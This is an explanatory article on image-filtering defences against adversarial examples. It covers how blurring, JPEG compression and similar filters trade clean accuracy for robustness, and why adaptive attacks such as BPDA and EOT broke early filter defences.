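# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in image-filtering defences: how smoothing strength shifts the balance

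## Adversarial images, filters and the two accuracies

A filtering defence removes fine detail from a picture before an image classifier processes it. It may blur the picture, compress it as a JPEG or run it through a denoising program. Engineers add a filter because an attacker can make the classifier name the wrong object by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. The alteration often resembles fine noise, which filters are good at removing. They also remove fine detail that belongs to the picture, so a system usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images with a filter than without one. Both this loss of accuracy and the protection gained depend on the filter and its strength, and the protection also depends on how much the attacker knows about the filter.

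An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. Today it is nearly always a neural network, which computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the network's answers on the training images get worse.

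### Perturbations and the perturbation limit

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. The adversarial perturbation, written δ below, is the difference between that input and the original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

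Their explanation of why such small changes are enough starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes each of n input values by ε, the most allowed, in whichever direction raises the total. If the weights have average size m, the total rises by ε·m·n. Each change is tiny, but their combined effect grows with the number of values, and images have many. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Random noise of the same size may look similar, but it does far less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel.

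An attacker with no restrictions could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, so every test fixes a perturbation limit, ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two common ways to measure the perturbation on the 0-to-1 scale. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither perfectly measures what people see.

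The most common limit is 8/255 in L-infinity. It lets the attacker change any number of colour values in the image, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

### Two datasets, two image sizes

Most of the evidence on filters comes from two public collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes. *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) tests several filters on it at the 8/255 limit. ImageNet is much larger. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) describe 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, which they feed to the network at 224×224 pixels.

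The difference in size matters for any filter that works on a small neighbourhood of pixels. A 5×5 blur window covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.05% of a 224×224 ImageNet image, so the same setting can heavily blur an object in the first and barely change it in the second. The attacker also has 49 times as many values to coordinate in an ImageNet image (150,528) as in a CIFAR-10 image (3,072). RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attack, uses a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and a tighter limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. It also has a CIFAR-10 ranking with an L2 limit of 0.5, which is a much weaker threat because a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value has an L2 size of about 1.74.

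### The defended system and its two accuracies

Write h for the filter. The defended system filters the image first and classifies the result, so its answer is f(h(x)). This notation follows Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*. Other papers choose other letters, and Guo and colleagues use h for the classifier and g for the filter. If y is the correct label, the designer wants one and the same h to achieve both of these:

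- f(h(x)) = y, when nobody has tampered with the image;
- f(h(x + δ)) = y, when an attacker has added a perturbation δ within the limit.

Tang and colleagues point out that the ideal h would be the exact inverse of the attack. The defender does not know δ, and usually does not know whether the image has been attacked at all, so in practice h is an approximation. Two extreme filters show the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. A filter that does nothing preserves the classifier's accuracy on clean images but stops no attack. A filter that paints every image the same grey defeats every attack by erasing the attacker's changes along with the rest of the image, but the classifier then gives every image the same label and labels one CIFAR-10 image in ten correctly.

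Each aim has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the system classifies correctly with the defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation limit. For N test images,

clean accuracy = (1/N) · number of images with f(h(xᵢ)) = yᵢ

robust accuracy = (1/N) · number of images with f(h(xᵢ + δᵢ)) = yᵢ

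where δᵢ is the perturbation that the attack found for image i. The price of a filter is the accuracy of f alone on clean images minus the clean accuracy of the defended system. Tang and colleagues put the aim for clean images a little differently, as f(h(x)) = f(x), so that the filter should leave the classifier's answer unchanged. That is a stricter demand in one respect, because a filter can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, and clean accuracy gives it credit for that.

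An unchanged image is always within the perturbation limit, so against the strongest possible attacker, a system's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy. Each clean image that a filter causes the network to misclassify lowers that maximum. Both accuracies also depend on which images N includes. Tang and colleagues attacked only the 39,156 ImageNet images that their network already classified correctly, about 78% of the 50,000. The undefended network scores 100% on such a set before any attack, and percentages calculated from it tend to be higher than percentages over all the images.

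### What the attacks do

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier's answer worse. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute it. Four attacks recur in work on filters:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves every value by ε in the harmful direction: x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).
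- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the perturbation limit.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, in its usual L2 form, searches for the smallest change that makes some wrong class outscore the right one.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a further gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which works from the model's outputs alone.

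In a static attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier f alone. Guo and colleagues call this setting "gray-box", and *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a newer filtering defence, calls it non-adaptive. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the filtered classifier f(h(x)), using methods that can work even when the filter has no usable gradient.

Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack, the perturbation limit and whether the attacker took account of the filter. *DRIFT* reports that its defence kept 74.30% of images correctly classified on a ResNet-v2 network under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 14.29% for JPEG compression at quality 75. These results are static, so they don't show how either filter would perform against an attacker who knew about it. Clean accuracy doesn't have this limitation because it involves no attacker.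 It was 84.66% for the paper's defence and 44.97% for JPEG at the harsher quality of 50.

A weak attack can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because another attack might succeed where the tested one failed. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, nearly all scored lower than their papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10%. Newer models show a similar but smaller gap. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench under both PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255, on the same 1,000 images. One classifier falls from 48.4% to 42.4% when AutoAttack replaces PGD, and another from 51.9% to 49.6%.

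### Adversarial training, and why filters appealed

The main alternative to filtering is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial images made during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a nested problem, min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], which means finding the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss that any allowed δ can cause. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with PGD, using the current network, and then updates the weights to improve the network's performance on the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, they used seven PGD steps at a limit of 8/255. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack in this training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit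 network with random noise, it still misclassified at least 86% of FGSM images, against 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM images.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which makes it a useful comparison for filters. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. On ImageNet, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 78.91% to 62.32%. Results have improved considerably since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%; its ImageNet counterpart at 4/255 has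 78.80% and 62.12%. However, where Bunzel could find an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust model's clean accuracy was still lower, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation, because seven attack steps per batch add seven gradient computations to every weight update. Mądry and colleagues found that the network has to be large, because small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label. Someone who has bought or already shipped a classifier may not be able to retrain it at all.

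Filters avoid all of this, which is why they attracted attention from about 2016, when Dziugaite and colleagues studied JPEG compression as a defence. A filter takes little computation and can go in front of almost any classifier without retraining; Guo and colleagues call such defences "model-agnostic". This suits the case Tang and colleagues had in mind, a classifier already in use that its owner cannot easily retrain. Filtering is also intuitive. If the perturbation is a kind of noise, the natural remedy is to filter it out, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) puts it, whether the filter works on the image or on the network's internal layers.

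Guo and colleagues judged that no earlier filter had proved very effective, and *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) lists Guo's defence among several that stronger attacks later broke. Tang and colleagues pointed out that smoothing relies on attacked images being noisier than clean ones, and doubted that this would hold for more advanced attacks.

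## Why filtering lowers accuracy on unperturbed images

On a clean image, everything that a filter changes is part of the picture. This can cost accuracy in three ways:

- Lost detail: the filter deletes texture or edges that the classifier uses to recognise the object.
- Unfamiliar input: the classifier learned from unfiltered images, and a filtered image looks unlike anything in its training data.
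- Merged classes: strong smoothing makes images of different classes so alike that no classifier could tell them apart.

The three causes overlap, but retraining the classifier on filtered images helps to separate them. Retraining removes the mismatch between training images and filtered test images, and the classifier may learn to use other cues in place of the lost detail. Retraining cannot help once filtering has made two images of different classes identical, because a classifier always gives identical inputs the same label.

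### Mean and median filters on a few pixels

A 3×3 mean filter replaces each pixel value with the average of the nine values in the window centred on it. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels in a flat grey area by 8 steps, up and down in a checkerboard pattern. Every window then holds five changes of one sign and four of the other, so eight of the nine cancel and the average is off by 8/9 of a step, one ninth of the original perturbation. In a 5×5 window the split is thirteen to twelve, which leaves one twenty-fifth of the perturbation.

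In a clean image, a cat's whisker might appear as a line one pixel wide and 60 steps brighter than its background. A 3×3 averaging window centred on the line contains three line pixels out of nine, so the filtered whisker is only 20 steps brighter than the background and three pixels wide. A 5×5 filter leaves it 12 steps brighter and five pixels wide. If an attacker raises every value in an area by 8, every average inside that area also rises by 8, so the filter removes none of the perturbation.

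A median filter sorts the values in the window and keeps the middle one. In a 3×3 window centred on a whisker one pixel wide, three pixels belong to the whisker and six to the background, so the filter erases the whisker. It leaves a single-pixel checkerboard unchanged, because five of the nine pixels share the centre pixel's value.

| Pattern on a flat background | 3×3 mean | 5×5 mean | 3×3 median |
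|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 1/9 remains | 1/25 remains | unchanged |
| One-pixel line | 1/3 remains | 1/5 remains | deleted |
| Same change across the whole window | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The coarseness of a pattern also affects how much of it a filter removes in real images, where perturbations are less regular than a checkerboard and backgrounds are rarely flat. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a study of attacks that plant a trigger pattern in the training data, strong mean filtering suppressed a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard but was much less effective against a coarser one. A filter's effect depends on a pattern's shape, not its origin, so it shrinks a whisker and a whisker-shaped perturbation by the same factor.

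### An ideal filter would cost nothing

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, analyse an idealised filter φ that does what a designer would want. It has two main properties:

- φ(x) = x for every clean image x;
- ‖φ(x + e) − φ(x)‖ < ‖e‖ for every deviation e from a clean image.

The filter leaves a clean image x unchanged and shrinks any deviation from it. Suppose a small perturbation a would fool the unfiltered classifier. With the filter, the classifier receives roughly x + Ja, where the matrix J describes how the filter's output responds to small changes in its input. Because Ja is smaller than a, the attack may fail. An attacker who knows the filter can compensate by submitting x + J⁻¹a, which the filter turns into roughly x + a, but J⁻¹a is larger than a. If the filter halves every deviation, an attack that needed a perturbation of 5/255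 now needs 10/255, which exceeds a limit of 8/255. If J has no inverse, the filter removes some patterns entirely, and any attack that depends on them fails.

The protection is limited even in theory. If the region of wrong answers is very close to the clean image, the attacker needs only a tiny perturbation and can enlarge it without exceeding the allowed size.

This filter would have no effect on clean accuracy, since f(φ(x)) = f(x) for every clean image. Stalder and colleagues concede that its first property is "broken in practice by every filter". Their own bilateral filter, a blur that preserves strong edges, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.5% to 69.0% even when they trained the network with it. The mean filter also lacks the other property, because it does not reduce a uniform shift. A real filter lowers clean accuracy only because φ(x) differs from x, and the size of the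 drop depends on how much the classifier relied on what the filter changed.

### How much classifiers rely on fine detail

Researchers have studied this by using a Fourier transform to split images into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad waves that carry large areas of colour and brightness, and high frequencies are fine ripples that carry texture and sharp edges. The highest frequency a pixel grid can hold is a checkerboard of single pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the rest, and a mean filter does this approximately.

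Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, put a low-pass filter in front of a network during both training and testing. On CIFAR-10 they kept 15×15 frequencies out of 32×32, or 22%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.4%. On ImageNet they kept 45×45 out of 224×224, or 4%, and it fell from 76.2% to 70.8%. Because the networks had learned from filtered images, these losses reflect missing detail, along with any classes that the filter made look alike, rather than unfamiliar input. The losses are small given how much the filter removed, which is consistent with natural images having most of their strength in the low frequencies.

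Much harsher low-pass filtering reduced the ImageNet pictures to simple blobs of colour. A network trained on these blobs still scored above 30%, far above chance for 1,000 classes but far below 76.2%. The lower score is probably due in part to the filtering making some classes look alike. Yin and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only high frequencies that people can barely see, and reached more than 50%. Fine detail therefore contains information about what is in the picture, and training a classifier for accuracy encourages it to use that detail.

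Results from the same study can be used to estimate how much accuracy a network loses because its input is unfamiliar. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 96.3% on clean test images and 72.7% on images with Gaussian blur, averaged over five strengths. The network trained behind the low-pass filter scored 89.3% on the same blurred images. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on other kinds of corruption, including other blurs but never Gaussian blur, and those networks scored 94.5% on the blurred images and 95.5% on clean ones. The blur had removed the same detail in every case, so most of the ordinary network's loss of 23.6 points came from unfamiliarity. Training behind a low-pass filter helped less on ImageNet, where the filtered network scored 58.0% on images with defocus blur and the ordinary network scored 50.2%.

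Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found images that a network classifies correctly only when their fine detail is present. They trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and split test images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight images that the network classified correctly from the whole picture and from the high-frequency part alone, but wrongly from the low-frequency part, even though that part looks almost identical to the original to a person. They selected these eight, so the examples show that the effect exists but not how common it is. When they separated strong from faint components by truncated singular value decomposition instead, they found far fewer such images, so which images suffer depends partly on the kind of filter.

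A network may classify an image correctly but misclassify its low-frequency version. Wang and colleagues point out that the network cannot be both accurate and robust on such an image. The low-frequency version is a slightly altered copy of the original. If the alteration is within the perturbation limit, an attacker can submit that copy and the network will misclassify it. A low-pass filter in front of the network makes the same alteration to every image, so the network misclassifies such images even without an attacker.

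Wang and colleagues also made the network itself less sensitive to fine detail by blending each weight in its first layer with the eight weights around it, without retraining the network. At the strongest setting, clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.03 (about 8/255) rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. The clean loss of 22.5 points is nearly six times the loss that Yin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with retraining. The comparison is rough because the networks and the smoothing differ, but one would expect a larger loss without retraining, since the later layers receive signals unlike those they were trained on.

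Unfamiliar input also lowers accuracy when networks are trained on filtered images and tested on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' networks trained on low-frequency images reached 61.7% to 77.1% accuracy on ordinary images, depending on how many frequencies were kept in training. Networks trained on the high-frequency parts never exceeded 20.0%, where guessing gives 10%. Yin and colleagues had reached more than 50% from high frequencies alone on the harder ImageNet task, but they used the same filter in training and testing. The mismatch between training and test images therefore probably caused much of the high-frequency networks' failure on ordinary images.

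Wang and colleagues tested an object detector, RetinaNet, on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Its score for finding and naming objects (mean average precision) fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when they fed it only low frequencies. They suggest that fine detail matters most for smaller objects. In 1,684 of the photographs, however, the detector recognised some objects better without the fine detail.

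### Perturbations at low frequencies

Removing high frequencies makes sense as a defence only if the perturbation lies in them. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image and measured the frequencies of the successful perturbations. Against an ordinary network, the perturbations were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, so they had a much larger share of high frequencies than natural images do, but a low-pass filter would still let part of them through. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, as natural images are. A low-pass filter in front of such a network would remove detail from the image and leave most of the perturbation.

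An attacker can also perturb frequencies that the filter keeps. When Yin and colleagues added waves of one frequency at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the very lowest frequencies. The waves had an L2 norm of 4, more than twice the maximum of 1.74 under the 8/255 limit, so the test doesn't show how well a low-frequency attack would work within that limit. Yin and colleagues still conclude that JPEG compression, or any other method that removes high frequencies, should not be expected to withstand a worst-case attack.

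Later work supports the view that no single frequency band is responsible. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. A filter that removes the right band for one network may therefore miss the right band for another.

### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

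The frequency studies show that networks use fragile detail, but not whether they need to. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which they do need it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

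With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of one weak feature gives the right label only about 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features still has mean η·y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, so the mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 in this example, can change the mean of each weak feature from η·y to −η·y. The average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack.

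No classifier can reach both 99.9% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature is correct but the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. A classifier cannot distinguish such an input from a clean input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so it must give both the same label and get one wrong. Only 5% of clean inputs have a wrong strong feature, so for each one the classifier labels correctly, it mislabels nineteen attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to 19δ. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%.

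In this model, a filtering defence would set all the weak features to zero. A classifier trained on the filtered data would use the strong feature and score 95%, so the lost detail lowers accuracy by about 5 points. A classifier that had learned to average the weak features would score 50%, which is chance level, because filtering removes all the information it uses. The further 45-point loss comes from applying the filter to a classifier that was never trained with it.

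Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. As they gave a simple linear classifier more of the weakly informative features, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues more broadly that high accuracy on familiar data often rests on shortcut correlations, and that methods that discourage these shortcuts often lower that accuracy.

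### Whether real images force the same choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in real images. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, or about 54 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the usual attacker can change each value by only 8. They found comparable gaps in MNIST, a set of house-number photographs and a subset of ImageNet, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images.

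They then prove that such gaps are enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. The model of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its normal distributions overlap.

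This proof doesn't show how to find such a classifier. It assumes we know every image that could belong to each class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. They attribute the loss of accuracy in practice to training methods. The most robust networks they tested did much better on their training images than on new ones, and adding dropout, a standard remedy for this problem, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, noting that networks might rely on fragile features even where a perfectly robust classifier exists. Putting a filter in front of such a network would still lower its accuracy.

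If Yang and colleagues are right, the damage from lost detail is avoidable in principle, because a classifier could do without the fragile features. Their argument is less reassuring about merged classes, since they measured distances between unfiltered images, and a mean filter can reduce the L-infinity distance between two images but never increase it. Suppose two images of different classes differ only in a one-pixel line, by 54 steps. To guarantee robustness at 8 steps, they need to be at least 16 apart. Filtering doesn't relax this requirement, because a uniform perturbation of 8 steps passes through a mean filter at full size. The 3×3 filter leaves the images 18 apart, which is just enough, but the 5×5 filter leaves them only about 11 apart. Real images of different classes usually differ in many places, so few pairs would come this close after light smoothing, but stronger smoothing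 reduces the margin further.

### Too much invariance

A network is invariant to a change if the change doesn't alter its answer. Defenders want invariance to perturbations, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network can be too invariant. The researchers looked for small changes to MNIST digits that make a person see a different digit but leave the network's answer the same. They made some examples by automatically searching for the closest image of another class, and one of them edited other digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At an L-infinity limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

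One of the networks tested was mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with the human labels on 12%. Among the automatic examples at a limit of 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an undefended network gave people's new label 33% of the time, whereas a network adversarially trained at that limit never did.

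Tramèr and colleagues tested trained networks, not filters, and a limit of 0.4 is almost thirteen times 8/255. Their argument still applies directly when a filter merges classes. If a filter turns a 3 and a slightly altered 3 that people read as a 5 into the same image, any classifier that receives that image must give both the same label.

Clean accuracy may not reveal that a filter erases details that separate one class from another. The defended networks in the main comparison all scored 99% on unmodified digits, because few MNIST images are close enough to another class for filtering to remove the difference. Photographs with small objects are a more realistic concern, since a change with a small L2 norm can cover such an object completely. If a filter is strong enough to erase the object, the classifier can't distinguish photographs with it from those without it. Accuracy would barely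 fall, however, on a test set of mostly large, centred objects.

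## How to measure the trade-off

To compare filters, an engineer needs to measure how much each one lowers accuracy on clean images and how much it raises accuracy under attack. The loss is easy to measure, but a weak attack overstates robust accuracy. This tends to inflate the gain and make a bad trade-off look good, so the engineer has to measure both effects before choosing a filter.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that the designer of a defence has to show that no attack can work, because one working attack is enough to show that the defence can fail. They also show that designers had often stopped searching for attacks too early.

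### How a filter can stall an attack

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. With a filter h in front of the classifier f, the chain rule makes this gradient equal to the loss gradient at the filtered image multiplied by the derivatives of h. If those derivatives are zero, the pixel gradient is also zero, even if the classifier is fragile.

Bit-depth reduction, which rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, can make a model seem more robust than it is. If the levels are 32 apart, values of 118 and 119 both round to 128, so the derivative is zero. PGD starting from the clean image therefore has a zero gradient everywhere and never moves, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy. Yet an attacker allowed to change each value by 8 could lower 118 to 110, which rounds to 96. The filter would then turn a change of 8 into one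 of 32.

This is gradient masking, an apparent gain in robustness that occurs because the defence keeps the attack from getting useful gradients. Rounding, which is also part of JPEG compression, causes what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients. Random filters cause stochastic gradients, which differ from run to run, so a single run may point the attack in the wrong direction. Defences that pass an image through a network many times can make the gradient vanish or explode. A mean filter causes none of these problems because it only adds up weighted pixel values, which an attacker can differentiate exactly.

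### Attacking through the filter

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with filters that have no usable gradient. In its simplest form, each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Apply the real filter to the current image and classify the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image.
3. Use that gradient to change the unfiltered image, as if the filter had changed nothing.

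The attacker approximates the gradient of loss(f(h(x))) with respect to x by the gradient of loss(f(z)) with respect to z, evaluated at z = h(x). This works because designers want h(x) to stay close to x. The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attacker can also replace the filter with any smooth function that resembles it, but only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used the replacement in the forward calculation, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

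The approximation in step 3 gets worse as the filter gets stronger, because h(x) moves further from x. A rise in measured robust accuracy at strong settings may therefore come partly from a weaker attack. A smooth replacement that imitates the filter more closely can help rule this out.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a way to attack random filters. At every step, the attacker applies the filter several times with new random choices, computes a gradient each time and follows the average. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss, so the attack targets the classifier's typical behaviour instead of its response to a single draw. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluations typically use 10 to 30 draws. An attacker can combine the two techniques against a filter that is both random and non-differentiable.

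### What adaptive attacks did to the early filters

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. All nine were claimed, without mathematical proof, to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole system. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

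Guo and colleagues' input transformations were among the six. They are cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variance minimization (which drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly) and image quilting (which rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images). Athalye and colleagues attacked cropping with EOT, bit-depth reduction and JPEG with BPDA, and total variance minimization and quilting with both methods combined. Their attacks made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label for all 1,000 ImageNet images tested, at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered.

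| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. EOT made the broader attack practical. Accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

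PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. Its designers had considered it too deep and too slow to differentiate, but BPDA does not need to differentiate it. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than the classifier had alone.

The networks used for these results are outdated, but neither technique depends on the classifiers of 2018. The same objection applies to any claim for a filter that rests on static attacks alone.

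### Signs that the attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest a masked gradient:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use the defended system's gradients does better than one that does. Thermometer encoding, which recodes each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, had 80% accuracy under its designers' gradient attack but only 67% on adversarial images made for a different network.
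- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the limit, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger perturbation limit barely increases the attack's success.

The unlimited attack is a simple check. With colour values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey. A classifier can't beat chance on identical images, so if measured accuracy is still above chance, the attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues warn that these checks may not catch every case of masking, so passing them all doesn't prove that the attack is strong.

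### Static and adaptive attacks in a 2026 benchmark

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, compared static and adaptive attacks on agents that control simulated robots from camera images. Each agent has a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will develop. The researchers put JPEG compression, a median filter or added Gaussian noise in front of four such agents and measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored:

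recovery = (score with filter under attack − score without filter under attack) / (clean score − score without filter under attack)

A recovery of 0 means the filter didn't help, 1 means it restored clean performance, and a negative value means it made performance worse. For example, if an agent scores 900 normally, 300 under attack, and 600 under attack with a filter, recovery is 0.5.

Averaged over eight tasks, JPEG and median filtering recovered the most performance under static attack, although neither restored it fully. They also lost the most when the attacker took them into account. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their fixed, structured operation, which an attacker can model. Gaussian noise lost less, but its recovery was weak throughout and sometimes negative, so an adaptive attack had little to remove. A small gap between static and adaptive results therefore does not show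 that a defence is good.

The average also hides differences between tasks. Filtering helped most when the agent had to slide a plate, a task with large and redundant visual cues. It helped least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, probably because smoothing blurs the thin pole the agent has to track.

The adaptive results may still overstate how well the filters work. Zhang and colleagues averaged over single-step and ten-step attacks, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. The recovery score also doesn't measure how much a filter reduces performance when there is no attack. And because the benchmark tests control agents, it supports the direction of the effect in image classifiers but not its size.

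### When the classifier learns to tolerate a random filter

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that most random filters are not random enough to make attacks much harder, even though the attacker can't know which version the system will apply. They repeated five published attacks that had relied on averaging over random draws of the filter, but used only one draw per step, and still reached success rates between 96.1% and 100%. Against Guo and colleagues' random crops, they reached 99.0% with 1,000 gradient computations, while the original attack had used 30,000 to reach 100%. One draw per step can work because an ordinary attack takes many small steps, which together average out the randomness.

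Averaging over several draws did help against heavier noise. Gao and colleagues tested it on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. At a noise level of 0.5, an attack with ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack with one draw per step. Both attacks used 1,000 gradient computations.

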